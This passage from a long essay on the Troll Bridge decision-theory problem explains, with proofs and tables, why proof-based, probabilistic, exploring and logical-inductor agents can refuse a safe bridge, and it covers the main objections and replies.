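| 2 and above | no | C → U = 10 | cross | +10 |

At world 0 every search succeeds, and the first one now keeps the agent off the bridge. At world 1, the search for ¬C → U = 10 fails, because at world 0 the agent stayed off and got 0. The search for C → U = 10 succeeds, because the agent didn't cross at world 0, which makes the sentence vacuously true there. The agent crosses, and the troll does nothing because PA is consistent at world 1. At every higher world, the sentence is also supported by a lower world where the agent crossed and got 10, and the agent crosses again. So it crosses in reality and gets 10.

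PA proves C → U = 10 for this agent, and it proves that the agent crosses exactly when PA is consistent. The agent could hardly do better, since it stays off the bridge only in the one world where crossing is dangerous. It differs from the original agent only in the order of four lines of code.

Now give the troll Fallenstein's trigger, so that it blows up the bridge if PA proves that the agent does not cross:

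| World | Does PA prove ¬C? | First search that succeeds | Action | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | ¬C → U = 10 | don't cross | 0 |
| 1 | yes | C → U = 10 | cross | −10 |
| 2 and above | no | ¬C → U = 0 | don't cross | 0 |

The difference arises at world 1, where the agent crosses for the same vacuous reason as before, but □¬C is true because the agent did not cross at world 0. The troll therefore blows up the bridge at world 1, so the search for a proof of C → U = 10 fails at every higher world. As a result, the agent refuses to cross in reality, even though PA does not prove ¬C and the bridge would have held.

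Fallenstein's trigger doesn't depend on the order of the agent's searches, because the argument requires only that the agent never crosses unless PA has proved a value for crossing other than −10. If PA also proves that crossing gives −10, the two proofs together imply ¬C, so PA proves ¬C and sets off the troll. Every agent that crosses only when PA has proved such a value will therefore refuse to cross this bridge.

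In his sketch, Demski assumes that PA proves crossing to be fatal and that the agent crosses anyway, and he wrongly concludes that PA is inconsistent (□⊥). When the agent checks not crossing first, these assumptions yield only □□⊥, meaning that PA *proves* that it is inconsistent. A consistent theory can prove this falsely, as PA does at world 1.

So no single troll keeps every agent off a safe bridge. The program that always crosses is unaffected by any of them. A proof-based agent with its searches reordered crosses when the troll checks whether PA is inconsistent. The same kind of calculation shows that the original agent crosses under Fallenstein's trigger if it searches for proofs in PA with ¬□⊥ added. But another troll stops that agent by blowing up the bridge if the stronger theory proves that the agent won't cross. The surviving claim is that each design of this kind has some troll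 whose bridge it wrongly refuses to cross.

### When tailoring the troll is unfair

A critic who may choose the troll after seeing the agent can make the agent fail in ways that prove nothing about its reasoning. Fallenstein's extreme case is an "evil" decision problem built around a particular agent, which rewards anyone who acts differently from that agent and punishes anyone who acts the same. Every agent loses its own evil problem, even though a very simple program wins it. This doesn't show that the agent reasoned badly, because if it had chosen differently, the problem's copy of it would have too, and it would still have been punished. In the Troll Bridge problem, by contrast, the agent would apparently have done better by crossing.

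A common standard of fairness is that the payoff should depend on what the agent does and not on how it decides. The original troll meets this standard because whether PA is consistent is a mathematical fact that doesn't vary between travellers, so any two programs that cross get the same payoff. Benson-Tilsen's guarantee for agents that play chicken still doesn't apply, because it also requires that PA can prove what each action pays, and PA can't prove what crossing pays without also proving whether PA is consistent.

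Fallenstein's trigger concerns what PA can prove about the particular agent, but it also gives every agent that crosses the same payoff. If an agent crosses, a sound PA cannot prove that it doesn't, so the agent gets 10. The trigger affects only what the agent can prove about crossing.

Demski's modified troll is harder to defend, because it can punish one program and spare another that behaves identically. Suppose one program is the single line "return cross", and another crosses if PA proves that crossing gives 10, and otherwise crosses anyway. Both always cross. The one-line program has no default, so it gets 10. The other program's search fails, because crossing gives −10 at world 0, so it reaches its last line and the troll blows up the bridge. Someone who thinks defaults are a bad reason to cross may accept this, but the outcome now plainly depends on how the program decides.

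One of the commenters on *Troll Bridge* wanted a single definition of a bad reason that would apply to every agent. One candidate was crossing even though there is a proof that crossing turns out badly. Demski objected that this begs the question, because it punishes any agent whose view of what would happen departs from what is provable. A stronger objection is that, with this trigger, if PA proves that crossing gives −10, then crossing does give −10, whatever the agent's code. Löb's theorem then applies to every program, so the proof always exists and the bridge blows up under any agent that crosses. Even the one-line program gets −10. Staying off is therefore the right choice, and the troll doesn't expose a mistake in any agent.

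Demski fits the troll's trigger to the theory he is attacking, and he admits that this leaves room for dispute. Some supporters of proof-based agents call the problem unfair and think it is perfectly reasonable for the agent to treat PA's consistency as something it controls.

The complaint about personal triggers can be answered, at least for the reordered agent. The troll can instead blow up the bridge if PA proves its own inconsistency (□□⊥), which is what Demski's sketch actually establishes. This is a fixed mathematical statement that doesn't mention the agent, and a supporter of reasoning in PA should find it nearly as alarming as an outright contradiction. It is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false at every higher world. The reordered agent stays off the bridge at world 0, crosses at world 1 and gets −10, and stays off at every higher world. The original agent, which crosses only at world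 0, also refuses this bridge.

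## Why an agent that weighs probabilities also refuses

An agent that weighs probabilities also refuses to cross the bridge, which is more surprising than the proof-based agent's refusal. The proof-based agent acts only on what it can prove, and it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. An agent that weighs probabilities doesn't need such a proof, so we would expect it to cross when the risk is small and the trip is worth it, as people do every day.

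Suppose an agent is 99% sure that its logic is sound. Crossing then looks like a bet with 99 chances in 100 of gaining 10 and one chance of losing 10:

0.99 · 10 − 0.01 · 10 = 9.8

The stream is worth 0, so with these payoffs the agent should cross even if it is only 51% sure. Readers of Demski's original post made roughly this argument, and he answered by adding a probabilistic version of the problem, in which the agent values crossing at −10.

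There was also a more technical reason for optimism. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem, a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, isn't an obstacle for agents that reason probabilistically. A sensible system can't obey the version of the theorem that replaces "provable" with "highly probable". Suppose the system can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a low probability. It can then prove "if 0 = 1 is highly probable, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the first half is false. The modified theorem would then require the system to prove 0 = 1.

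This doesn't help the agent at the bridge, because the troll argument doesn't use the replacement. It applies the ordinary theorem to ordinary proofs in PA, and the agent must assign probability 1 to whatever PA proves.

### The agent and its troll

Let P be the agent's probability distribution over mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own action. Demski assumes that P respects logic, meaning that it gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes. Sentences that PA leaves open can have any probability in between. The assumption is as idealised as a halting oracle, since the agent must know every consequence of PA's axioms, though Demski thinks the argument still works for agents that find proofs only gradually.

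The two programs are:

```
Agent A:     if P(cross) = 0,                        return cross
             if P(don't cross) = 0,                  return don't cross
             if E[U | cross] > E[U | don't cross],   return cross
             otherwise                               return don't cross

Universe U:  if A = cross and P(cross) = 0,          return -10
             if A = cross and P(cross) > 0,          return +10
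             if A = don't cross,                     return 0
```

The first two lines of the agent's program are a chicken rule for probabilities. They prevent the division by zero that Demski and Garrabrant describe for agents that know their own behaviour. The last two lines apply evidential decision theory, with ties going to not crossing.

The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the P(cross) = 0 line. An agent that crosses this way was certain that it wouldn't, so its beliefs were wrong. Someone who thinks agents should act on their probabilities would agree that this is a bad reason to cross. The condition P(cross) = 0 is the probabilistic counterpart of the trigger "PA proves that the agent does not cross".

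### The proof

As before, C stands for "the agent crosses" and B for C → U = −10. We again want to show that PA proves □B → B. The note after each line gives the assumption that line uses.

1. Suppose □B, so PA proves that crossing gives −10.
2. Suppose also C, so the agent crosses.
3. Either P(C) = 0, or the agent compared the two expected values and crossing came out higher. *(The agent's code: only two lines return "cross".)*
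4. Suppose the agent made the comparison, so P(C) > 0. By □B, PA refutes "the agent crosses and gets something other than −10", so that sentence has probability 0. All the probability of crossing therefore lies on −10, and E[U | C] = −10. *(P respects logic.)*
5. PA proves that not crossing gives 0, so E[U | ¬C] = 0. The comparison would have kept the agent off the bridge, which contradicts line 2. *(The universe's code, and again P respects logic.)*
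6. So the agent didn't cross because of the comparison. It crossed because P(C) = 0.
7. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10. *(The troll's trigger.)*
8. Dropping the supposition C gives B, and dropping □B gives □B → B.

PA can carry out this argument if it can describe P and prove that P respects logic. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves B, and the agent has to give B probability 1.

An agent like this doesn't need a proof to cross, which one might raise as an objection at line 3. A rule of thumb that gives a 99% chance of a safe crossing would be enough, so the proof-based derivation doesn't carry over unchanged. But line 4 falls under the supposition that PA has already proved crossing fatal. An agent that respects logic can't keep its 99% estimate alongside that proof, so the rule of thumb has no influence within the supposition.

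Showing that the agent actually stays off the bridge requires one more assumption. B fixes the value of crossing only if P(C) is above 0, and if P(C) were 0, the agent would cross and the bridge would blow up. Demski says that the agent never actually reaches the chicken-rule lines. This follows if PA is sound and P gives positive probability to every sentence that PA doesn't refute. P(C) could then be 0 only if PA refuted C, but then the agent would cross and PA would have proved something false. So P(C) is above 0. If P(¬C) were 0, the agent would stay off at once. Otherwise it compares −10 with 0 and stays off.

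Since P(C) is in fact above 0, the troll's condition doesn't hold. The bridge is safe, and the agent gives up 10.

### Where the probability of crossing lies

The agent can refuse to cross and still think that its reasoning has only a 1% chance of failing. The value of 9.8 is calculated from that 1%, whereas the −10 is calculated from the probability of failure given that the agent crosses, which is 100%.

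Let F be the sentence "P(C) = 0", which describes the failure that the troll punishes. If F is true, the agent crosses, by the first line of its program. Conversely, B tells us that crossing gives −10, and the universe pays −10 only if F is true. So PA proves

C ↔ F.

The agent crosses if and only if it is certain that it won't. This is consistent, because in reality P(C) is above 0 and the agent doesn't cross. Since P respects this proof, P(C) = P(F), so an agent that gives failure a 1% chance also gives crossing a 1% chance, and both probabilities cover the same cases.

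Evidential decision theory judges an action by what happens within that 1%. *Evidential and Causal Decision*, a chapter of lecture notes, represents a proposition as a region in the space of possibilities. The region's value is the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their probability conditional on the proposition. The region's size relative to the whole space doesn't matter. Here the region where the agent crosses is small, and the bridge blows up everywhere in it.

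The calculation that gave 9.8 used P(F), the probability that the agent's reasoning fails. The agent uses P(F | C), the probability that its reasoning has failed *if it crosses*. By Bayes' rule,

P(F | C) = P(F) / (P(F) + P(C | ¬F) · P(¬F)),

because an agent whose reasoning has failed in this way is certain to cross. The result depends heavily on P(C | ¬F), the chance that the agent would cross with its reasoning intact. If we set P(F) at 1% and treat P(C | ¬F) as something we can choose, we get:

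| P(C \| ¬F) | P(F \| C) | E[U \| C] |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 9.8 |
| 10% | 9.2% | 8.2 |
| 1% | 50.3% | −0.05 |
| 0 | 100% | −10 |

The top and bottom rows both look self-fulfilling. If the agent expects to cross whenever its reasoning works, crossing is worth 9.8, so it crosses. If it expects to cross only when its reasoning fails, crossing is worth −10, so it doesn't cross. Löb's theorem, rather than the payoffs, favours the bottom row. PA refutes "the agent crosses and gets 10", and an agent that respects logic must give a refuted sentence probability zero. The only remaining cases in which it crosses are those where its reasoning fails, so crossing becomes purely a symptom of failure, much as smoking is a symptom of disease in the older Smoking Lesion problem.

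We can check this on the chain of worlds with a simple model. The agent at each world divides all its probability among the lower-numbered worlds, giving each a positive probability. A sentence then has probability 0 exactly when it is false at every lower world, which is when PA refutes it. From world 2 upwards, the agent gives world 0 a probability of 1%.

| World | P(cross) | What decides | Action | U |
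|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | P(cross) = 0 | cross | −10 |
| 1 | 1 | P(don't cross) = 0 | don't cross | 0 |
| 2 and above | 0.01 | −10 is less than 0 | don't cross | 0 |

World 0 has no worlds below it, so every sentence has probability 0 there, and the agent crosses and gets blown up. At world 1, all the agent's probability is on world 0, where it crossed, so it is certain that it will cross and does the opposite. From world 2 on, it can compare the two actions properly, but it has crossed only in world 0, so the expected value of crossing is −10. Lowering the probability of world 0 from 1% to one in a billion would make crossing less likely but leave its expected value at −10.

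Swapping the agent's first two lines doesn't help either. The agent would then stay off the bridge at world 0, cross at world 1 because P(cross) = 0, and get −10 there. From world 2 on, it would refuse to cross, as before.

### An explosion that costs almost nothing

An agent often refuses a good bet because it is too cautious. It might consider the explosion so bad that no chance of a safe crossing, however high, makes up for it. One of Demski's readers suspected that the agent at the bridge was giving too much weight to the worst case.

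Demski replied by making the explosion nearly harmless. Suppose it has a utility of −0.000001 instead of −10, while a safe crossing still has a utility of 10. An agent that weighed the risk would now cross unless it put the probability that its reasoning works below about one in ten million. At 99% confidence, the expected utility of crossing would be almost exactly 9.9.

The proof still works. Line 4 now gives E[U | C] = −0.000001, which is less than 0, so the comparison still can't be why the agent crossed. The agent ends up certain that crossing would lose it a millionth of a point, so it refuses. It would refuse even if a safe crossing were worth a million points, because it assigns a safe crossing zero probability.

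The agent refuses whenever the explosion is worse than wading, however small the difference, whereas a merely cautious agent would respond to the size of the risk. Suppose the explosion left the agent 0.000001 better off than wading. On the chain of worlds, the agent would still cross at world 0 and stay off at world 1. At world 2, though, the expected value of crossing would be +0.000001, so the agent would cross, and it would get 10 because P(cross) is above 0 there. It would cross at every higher world too. Changing the explosion from 0.000001 worse than wading to 0.000001 better therefore raises what the agent receives from 0 to 10, even though the explosion never happens.

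### When ties favour crossing

The agent stays off the bridge when the two actions have equal expected value. Demski calls this choice arbitrary and says he made it to reduce the number of cases. If the agent crossed on a tie, it would have a third way to get onto the bridge.

Demski has the troll blow up the bridge after a tie as well. The derivation then continues as before. If PA proves that crossing gives −10 and the agent crosses anyway, it did so because P(C) = 0 or because of a tie, and the troll blows up the bridge in either case. So PA still proves B. The agent then compares −10 for crossing with 0 for staying off, which isn't a tie, and stays off.

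The original troll may already be enough, because line 4 of the proof rules out a tie if P(C) is above 0 and P behaves like an ordinary probability distribution. Whether P behaves this way in every case that a proof in PA has to cover depends on what "respects logic" means. In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski distinguishes two senses of the phrase, giving probability 1 to what is provable and giving probability 0 to what is refutable. They are equivalent if the logic is consistent. If it's inconsistent, every sentence is both provable and refutable, so no distribution can do both. PA can't prove its own consistency, so a proof in PA has to cover this case.

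If refutable sentences get probability 0, an inconsistent PA gives P(C) = 0. The agent crosses through its first line and the original troll blows up the bridge, so the proof works without any change to the trigger. If provable sentences get probability 1, an inconsistent PA gives every sentence probability 1. Neither of the agent's first two lines applies, and the sums for crossing and not crossing are equal. An agent that crosses on ties then crosses with P(C) = 1, and the original troll lets it pass. That safe crossing makes B false in a case that PA can't rule out, so PA can't prove B. On the chain of worlds, this agent crosses at every world from 2 upwards and collects 10. Demski's extra condition prevents the safe crossing.

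Adding the condition does make the troll look more tailored to the agent, and it is fair to object to that. But the condition matters only for an agent that crosses when its options tie and whose probabilities fail in this way. An agent that stays off when they tie refuses to cross the original troll's bridge under either sense of "respects logic".

### A refusal that no prior can change

An agent could have a good reason to refuse. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that its reasoning is unsound, and that it would cross whether or not it is. Crossing then has an expected value of 0.4 · 10 − 0.6 · 10 = −2, so it should take the stream. We may think the agent is far too pessimistic about PA, but it is choosing well given what it believes. We could also point out to it that mathematicians have used PA for more than a century without finding a contradiction. If this persuaded the agent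 to lower its estimate to 40%, crossing would be worth 2 and it would cross.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski says the result would be totally reasonable if the argument showed only that an agent won't cross when it thinks PA is likely enough to be inconsistent. It bothers him that the agent refuses whatever its prior, the probability it gave to failure before it considered crossing. He makes this difference the first test of whether something is a real Troll Bridge problem.

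Evidence for PA's consistency doesn't make the Troll Bridge agent willing to cross. Because P(C) = P(F), P(C) falls along with the agent's estimate of failure, P(F), from 60% to 1% and then to one in a billion, while E[U | C] stays at −10. Lowering P(F) would make the agent cross only if it reached exactly 0. The agent would then be certain that it won't cross, so the first line of its program would make it cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge.

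## Agents that explore and agents that learn logic over time

An agent that no argument can persuade to cross the bridge might still learn by crossing once, seeing the bridge hold, and revising its beliefs. One commenter on *Troll Bridge* pointed out that an agent that survived would also have evidence from an outsider, the troll, that its logic was consistent.

The agents described so far never get this evidence, because they cross only if their reasoning has failed. The standard remedy for learning agents is exploration, which means making the agent try each action now and then, whatever it expects to happen. This works at an ordinary bridge.

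### From the chicken rule to random exploration

Demski argues that exploration is a relative of the chicken rule. He links them through four rules, each a small change from the one before:

- If you prove that you won't take an action, take it.
- If you give an action probability 0, take it.
- If you give an action a probability below some small number ε, take it.
- Take the action at random with probability ε.

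The proof rule and the probability-0 rule coincide for an agent that gives probability 0 to everything PA refutes and to nothing else.

Conditional expectations are undefined when an action has probability 0 and unreliable when its probability is just above 0. Raising the threshold from 0 to ε deals with the second problem. *Musings on Exploration*, a self-described polemic against exploration rules, explains that dividing by a small probability magnifies any error. Suppose an agent thinks it will cross with probability 0.001, and cross safely with probability 0.0009. Its chance of safety given that it crosses is then 90%. If the 0.0009 is too high by 0.0005, the correct figure is 40%. The agent also has little experience of actions it rarely takes.

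An agent that applies the ε threshold every round behaves much as if it were tossing a coin. It crosses whenever it gives crossing a probability below ε. If it predicts itself well, it notices this and raises the probability, so the rule stops applying and the probability drifts down again. The agent therefore crosses occasionally, at times it can't predict, whereas random exploration gets the same unpredictability from an outside source.

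The rules also do similar jobs. The chicken rule ensures that the agent's beliefs leave every action possible, so that the agent can reason about each one. Exploration ensures that the agent's experience includes every action. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* presents exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that learn, and explains that without it, someone who bets that an untaken action would turn out terribly never has to pay up, so they can repeat the bet next round.

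In practice, a sound agent never has to act on the first two rules, but it repeatedly acts on the last two. A troll that punishes the chicken rule therefore never blows up a sound agent's bridge, while a troll that punishes exploration does so regularly.

Demski thinks the troll should punish exploration, because his troll objects to anyone who crosses for a reason other than that crossing is a good idea. An agent that crosses because a coin came up heads hasn't judged whether it should cross. It isn't crossing to find out what happens either, because it would explore just as readily if it already knew.

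### The exploring agent's proof

The agent now faces the bridge many times. Its program and the universe's are as follows, for each round:

```
Agent A:     with probability ε, explore:
                 flip a coin and return cross or don't cross
             if P(cross) = 0,                        return cross
             if P(don't cross) = 0,                  return don't cross
             if E[U | cross] > E[U | don't cross],   return cross
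             if E[U | cross] < E[U | don't cross],   return don't cross
             otherwise                               return either at random

Universe U:  if A = cross and A was exploring,       return -10
             if A = cross and P(cross) = 0,          return -10
             if A = cross for any other reason,      return +10
             if A = don't cross,                     return 0
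```

In Demski's version, the troll's second condition is that PA is inconsistent. The condition used here, P(cross) = 0, comes from the probabilistic problem and makes one step of the proof easier to follow. As before, P respects logic and gives refuted sentences probability 0. C stands for "the agent crosses on this round" and B stands for C → (U = −10).

1. Suppose □B, so PA proves that crossing on this round gives −10.
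2. Suppose also C.
3. The agent crossed because it was exploring, because P(C) = 0, because crossing had the higher expected value, or because the two values tied.
4. If P(C) is above 0, crossing neither came out higher nor tied, because □B fixes its expected value at −10, as in the earlier probabilistic proof.
5. The agent was therefore exploring, or P(C) was 0. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, and U = −10.
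6. Dropping the suppositions gives □B → B, and by Löb's theorem PA proves B.

The agent gives B probability 1 and stays off the bridge whenever it isn't exploring. Exploration only gives the agent another bad reason to cross, which the troll also punishes.

It has also made B harder to dismiss. B was vacuously true for the earlier agents because they never crossed, but this agent sometimes crosses and gets −10 every time.

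### What the agent's record would show

Let ε be 2%, and let the agent face the bridge 10,000 times. It explores on about 200 rounds and crosses on about 100 of them. Compare it with an agent that explores just as often but crosses on every other round:

| Agent | Crossings while exploring | Other crossings | Average result of crossing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses unless exploring | 100 | 0 | −10 | −1,000 |
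| Crosses unless exploring | 100 | 9,800 | +9.8 | +97,000 |

Both agents face the same troll, and each one's past results support its current behavior. The agent that refuses to cross has tried crossing a hundred times, and the bridge blew up every time. A careful statistician with only that record would advise it not to cross.

Separating exploratory crossings from non-exploratory ones wouldn't help, because the agent has never crossed without exploring and so has no data on what happens when it does. *Predictable Exploration* describes this as a general limitation. Random exploration teaches an agent what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when others can predict its action.

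The post's example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a large box only if it expects the agent to leave a small prize alone. An agent that nearly always takes both the box and the prize will find the box empty when it occasionally leaves the prize, because the predictor expected it to take both. It learns that leaving the prize loses money, even though the box would have been full if it had left the prize reliably.

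### Logical inductors at the bridge

The exploring agent knows every consequence of PA's axioms from the start, so it never gets to try the bridge while still uncertain about them. A logical inductor learns those consequences over time. It runs a market in mathematical sentences, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price serves as the sentence's probability. The traders are programs, each written to exploit some pattern, and a theorem prover adds newly proved sentences every day. The inductor sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. It can therefore learn patterns in mathematics well before they are proved.

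We can build an agent on this market. On each round it takes the action with the highest expected utility according to current prices, except that it sometimes explores. If it starts out optimistic about the bridge, it crosses on the first ordinary round, gets 10, and carries on.

Demski claims that this doesn't last. The agent may cross safely for a long time and seem to have learned that the bridge is safe, but eventually it will find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. He calls this case even more frustrating than the others.

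Suppose that happens halfway through the 10,000 rounds. By then, the agent has had about 4,900 safe crossings and 50 explosions from exploring. Over the remaining rounds, it crosses only to explore and adds another 50 explosions. By the end, its average reward from crossing is 9.6, but it still refuses to cross except when exploring.

The proof can overrule thousands of successful crossings because it is about future rounds, so no earlier crossing contradicts it. It assumes that the market's prices are reliable on sentences of this kind, which they become only after some time, so it doesn't cover the early rounds. Once the agent has stopped choosing to cross, it crosses only when it explores. Those crossings all end badly, so it sees no evidence against the proof.

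The 2019 post omits the argument for this claim, on the grounds that it is a little more complicated than the probabilistic one. Demski had sketched the argument in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), where he credited the ideas mainly to Eisenstat and said he had not checked the argument in detail. No full proof seems to have appeared since.

In the sketch, a safe crossing pays 10, staying off pays 5 and an explosion pays 0. The agent also differs a little, because it picks a policy using the market's early beliefs and carries it out using later ones. The argument runs like this:

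1. Suppose that by the early stage the theorem prover has proved that crossing on round *n* gives 0.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses on round *n*.
3. If *n* is large enough, the market has absorbed the proof, and the agent doesn't pick a policy that crosses. So it must be exploring.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
5. For large enough *n*, then, a proof that crossing gives 0 would make it true. By Löb's theorem, crossing does give 0.

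The argument depends mostly on line 3. A logical inductor's prices come to reflect proofs in the long run, but the argument requires that they do so by the round in question and that PA can prove they do.

### A rich trader who wants to cross

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted the sketch. He warned that "sufficiently large" and Löb's theorem both need great care, though he said he hadn't thought his comment through too carefully. As a test case, he suggested a single trader that starts with 90% of the market's wealth and really wants the agent to cross, and he asked what happens when the trader tries to make it cross.

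Such a trader would buy shares that pay off if the agent crosses safely, which raises the expected value of crossing. This could undermine the argument, because the trader might keep the price up even after a proof that crossing is bad. The agent would then cross despite the proof, and since the troll doesn't punish crossing for this reason, the agent would get its 10. A proof that crossing is bad would no longer lead to a bad outcome, so the argument could not use Löb's theorem.

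Demski replied that it depends on the inductor. In one version, a sentence's probability jumps to 100% as soon as the theorem prover proves it. The rich trader's shares would then become worthless, eliminating the trader. In another version, the probability approaches 100% quickly but doesn't jump there. Demski would have been surprised if this changed the result, but he could see how it might block the proof, and he agreed that someone should check.

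*Passing Troll Bridge*, a follow-up from early 2018, addresses the question. It uses payoffs of 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for not crossing and 0 for an explosion, and its conclusion depends on how the market is run.

The inductor whose probabilities jump to 100% probably ends up refusing to cross, as Demski had said.

The standard inductor also appears able to fail, because of a loophole in its budget rules. The market shrinks any bet that could lose a trader more than its budget, and it calculates the possible loss from the cases that the theorem prover hasn't yet ruled out. Once the prover has proved a sentence, no remaining case makes a buyer of that sentence lose money, so the market lets anyone buy as much of it as they like. A trader with almost no money can wait for the proof and then order the largest number of shares it can name, which outweighs the rich trader's bets, however rich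 that trader is. The price then follows the proof, so the agent refuses to cross.

The post then closes the loophole by making the number of shares a trader can move depend on its remaining budget and its winnings. Christiano's rich trader, which the post calls an enforcer, can then succeed by buying shares in a safe crossing whenever their price, conditional on crossing, drops below 51 cents, and spending more as the price drops further. Staying off the bridge is worth 0.5, so this keeps the expected value of crossing slightly higher, and the agent crosses whenever it isn't exploring.

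The enforcer also makes money, because it pays about 51 cents for shares that pay a dollar on every crossing except the rare exploratory ones. Traders who bet against it lose nearly every time, so if it starts with enough money, they should never catch up. A penniless trader with a proof can no longer overwhelm it. The post's author explained in a comment that if this agent saw a proof that the bridge will explode, it would not believe the proof, so no such proof turns up.

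The argument relies on an unproven result similar to gambler's ruin, the theorem that someone who keeps playing at bad odds eventually goes broke. The result would have to show that a poorer player at bad odds almost never overtakes a much richer opponent, which the author was extremely confident is true. The argument also assumes that evidence of safe crossings reaches the theorem prover at least as quickly as evidence of explosions.

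The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it by making rapidly growing bets on settled sentences. The author says that every good property proved for the original still carries over, but calls the construction "horribly hacky".

Christiano's doubt was therefore reasonable. An agent that gradually learns logic stops crossing the bridge if a proof can change its beliefs no matter who bets against the proof. The standard inductor seems to work that way, but only because of a detail in how it limits bets. Demski's claim that the agent eventually stops crossing is plausible for that design, but he has not published a proof.

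### Löb's theorem for a limited search

Another commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought that any agent with limited time to search for proofs might avoid the problem. The objection is a dilemma about what □ means.

If □B means that PA proves B, the derivation fails at the step that concludes that the agent wouldn't have chosen to cross, because the agent may not have found the proof and could still think that crossing looks good. If □B instead means that the agent's own search finds a proof of B, that step works. But the search can find proofs of only finitely many sentences, so those sentences don't form a theory that contains PA, and Löb's theorem applies only to such theories.

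Demski accepted the second reading but denied that it lets the agent avoid the problem. The search is finite, but the argument about the search takes place in PA, which has no limit on proof length. He referred the commenter to a bounded version of Löb's theorem by Andrew Critch.

Write □ₖP for "P has a proof in PA of at most *k* symbols". Let P(*k*) be a sentence about *k*, such as "if the agent with search limit *k* crosses, it gets −10". Roughly, Critch showed that if PA proves

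□ₖP(*k*) → P(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold,

then PA proves P(*k*) itself for every *k* above some threshold, which may be higher. The limit on the proof's length doesn't have to be *k*. It can be much smaller, as long as it grows sufficiently faster than the number of digits in *k*.

The usual bridge argument applies to an agent that checks every proof up to *k* symbols and values crossing at −10 if it finds a proof of B. PA can prove from the agent's code that a proof of B within the limit would stop the agent from choosing to cross, which is the step the derivation needs. A single general proof covers every large *k*. Applying it to a particular agent means filling in that agent's *k*, which adds only a few digits, so the proof stays well under the limit and the agent can find it, as Eisenstat's bounded agent can.

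The theorem doesn't cover agents whose search limit is below the threshold. An agent that can read only very short proofs may cross the bridge because it can't find the proof that would stop it, but more computing power could change that. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent that searches selectively will find the proof. Demski conceded that a bounded search may miss it and that the argument needs further assumptions.

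It also doesn't settle Christiano's question. Critch's theorem assumes that a short enough proof of P(*k*) would make P(*k*) true. At the bridge, that assumption holds only if the agent acts on the proof when it finds it. An agent designed to check all proofs up to a fixed length and obey them will do this. For a market of traders, this requires showing that the price moves soon enough, and the enforcer is there to stop it from moving.

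### Learners that don't use proofs

Most learning agents don't prove theorems about themselves. A typical reinforcement learner estimates the reward from each action, updates that estimate after each try, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't need a chicken rule, because its choices don't depend on what can be proved about its behaviour. But it does need to explore, so a troll can still blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore.

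Whether the troll wins depends on the learner's initial estimate of the value of crossing. Suppose the learner knows that staying off the bridge is worth 0, and after each crossing it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it got.

- If its estimate for crossing starts at +1, it crosses on the first ordinary round and gets 10. The estimate rises to 1.9, and it crosses again. In the long run the estimate stays close to 9.8, with a small dip after each exploratory crossing.
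- If the estimate starts at −1, the learner crosses only when exploring. The first explosion lowers the estimate to −1.9, and later ones push it towards −10.

Bad luck can also make a mildly optimistic learner avoid the bridge. If the learner that starts with an estimate of +1 happens to be exploring the first time it crosses, its estimate falls to −0.1, and it won't choose the bridge again. Once the estimate has reached 9.8, it would take seven explosions in a row to have the same effect.

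*Musings on Exploration* argues that trolls like this can defeat almost any learning method. It considers the standard solutions to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide time between trying them and playing the best one. Some methods try machines at random, and the troll can punish the random choices. Others add a bonus to a machine's score for what the gambler would learn by playing it, and the troll can blow up the bridge when that bonus is high.

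The post makes a possible exception for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. A commenter objected that this is still randomisation, and the author agreed that a troll could punish any crossing that wasn't the agent's top-ranked option. Even people might never learn to cross if the troll acted whenever they thought, "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens."

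The post concludes that Troll Bridge is unfair. It argues that we shouldn't expect any agent to do well, because randomised trials are one of the main ways to learn what causes what and the troll attacks an agent's ability to learn from them. This is a convincing objection to punishing exploration. But these trolls defeat only the learners that start with too low an estimate of the value of crossing. For reinforcement learners, they therefore fail Demski's first test of a real Troll Bridge problem, which is that the agent refuses to cross whatever its prior.

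One can easily build a stricter troll that passes. This troll blows up the bridge unless the agent has a history of successful crossings that justifies another one. It punishes a pessimistic learner, which crosses only to explore, and now also an optimistic learner, which crosses on a hunch. No agent can make the first successful crossing, because it would require an earlier one.

Under Demski's other test, the agent must fail every time, and we must still feel that it has a way out. The stricter troll leaves no way out, so a learner that stays off the bridge after being blown up at every attempt is behaving sensibly. At the original bridge, by contrast, it seems that the agent could simply walk across safely.

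### Judging agents by their guarantees

If the problem arises only for agents that respect logic, one response is to stop building theories around such agents. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who works on the mathematics of learning, has argued for something close to this in exchanges with Demski.

Kosoy says that Demski asks what happens inside an algorithm, while she asks what the algorithm can guarantee. These guarantees are usually regret bounds, which limit how much reward an agent loses compared with the best available policy and don't refer to proofs or beliefs. She trusts her approach more because we can only speculate about how intelligent agents work, but we ought to be able to say what one is. She could see how good prediction helps an agent get good results, but was not convinced that formal logic does too.

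She did not want agents to ignore mathematics. One of her proposals is a reinforcement learner connected to a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. It would learn about computations the way it learns about everything else, by running them and looking for regularities, without proving theorems.

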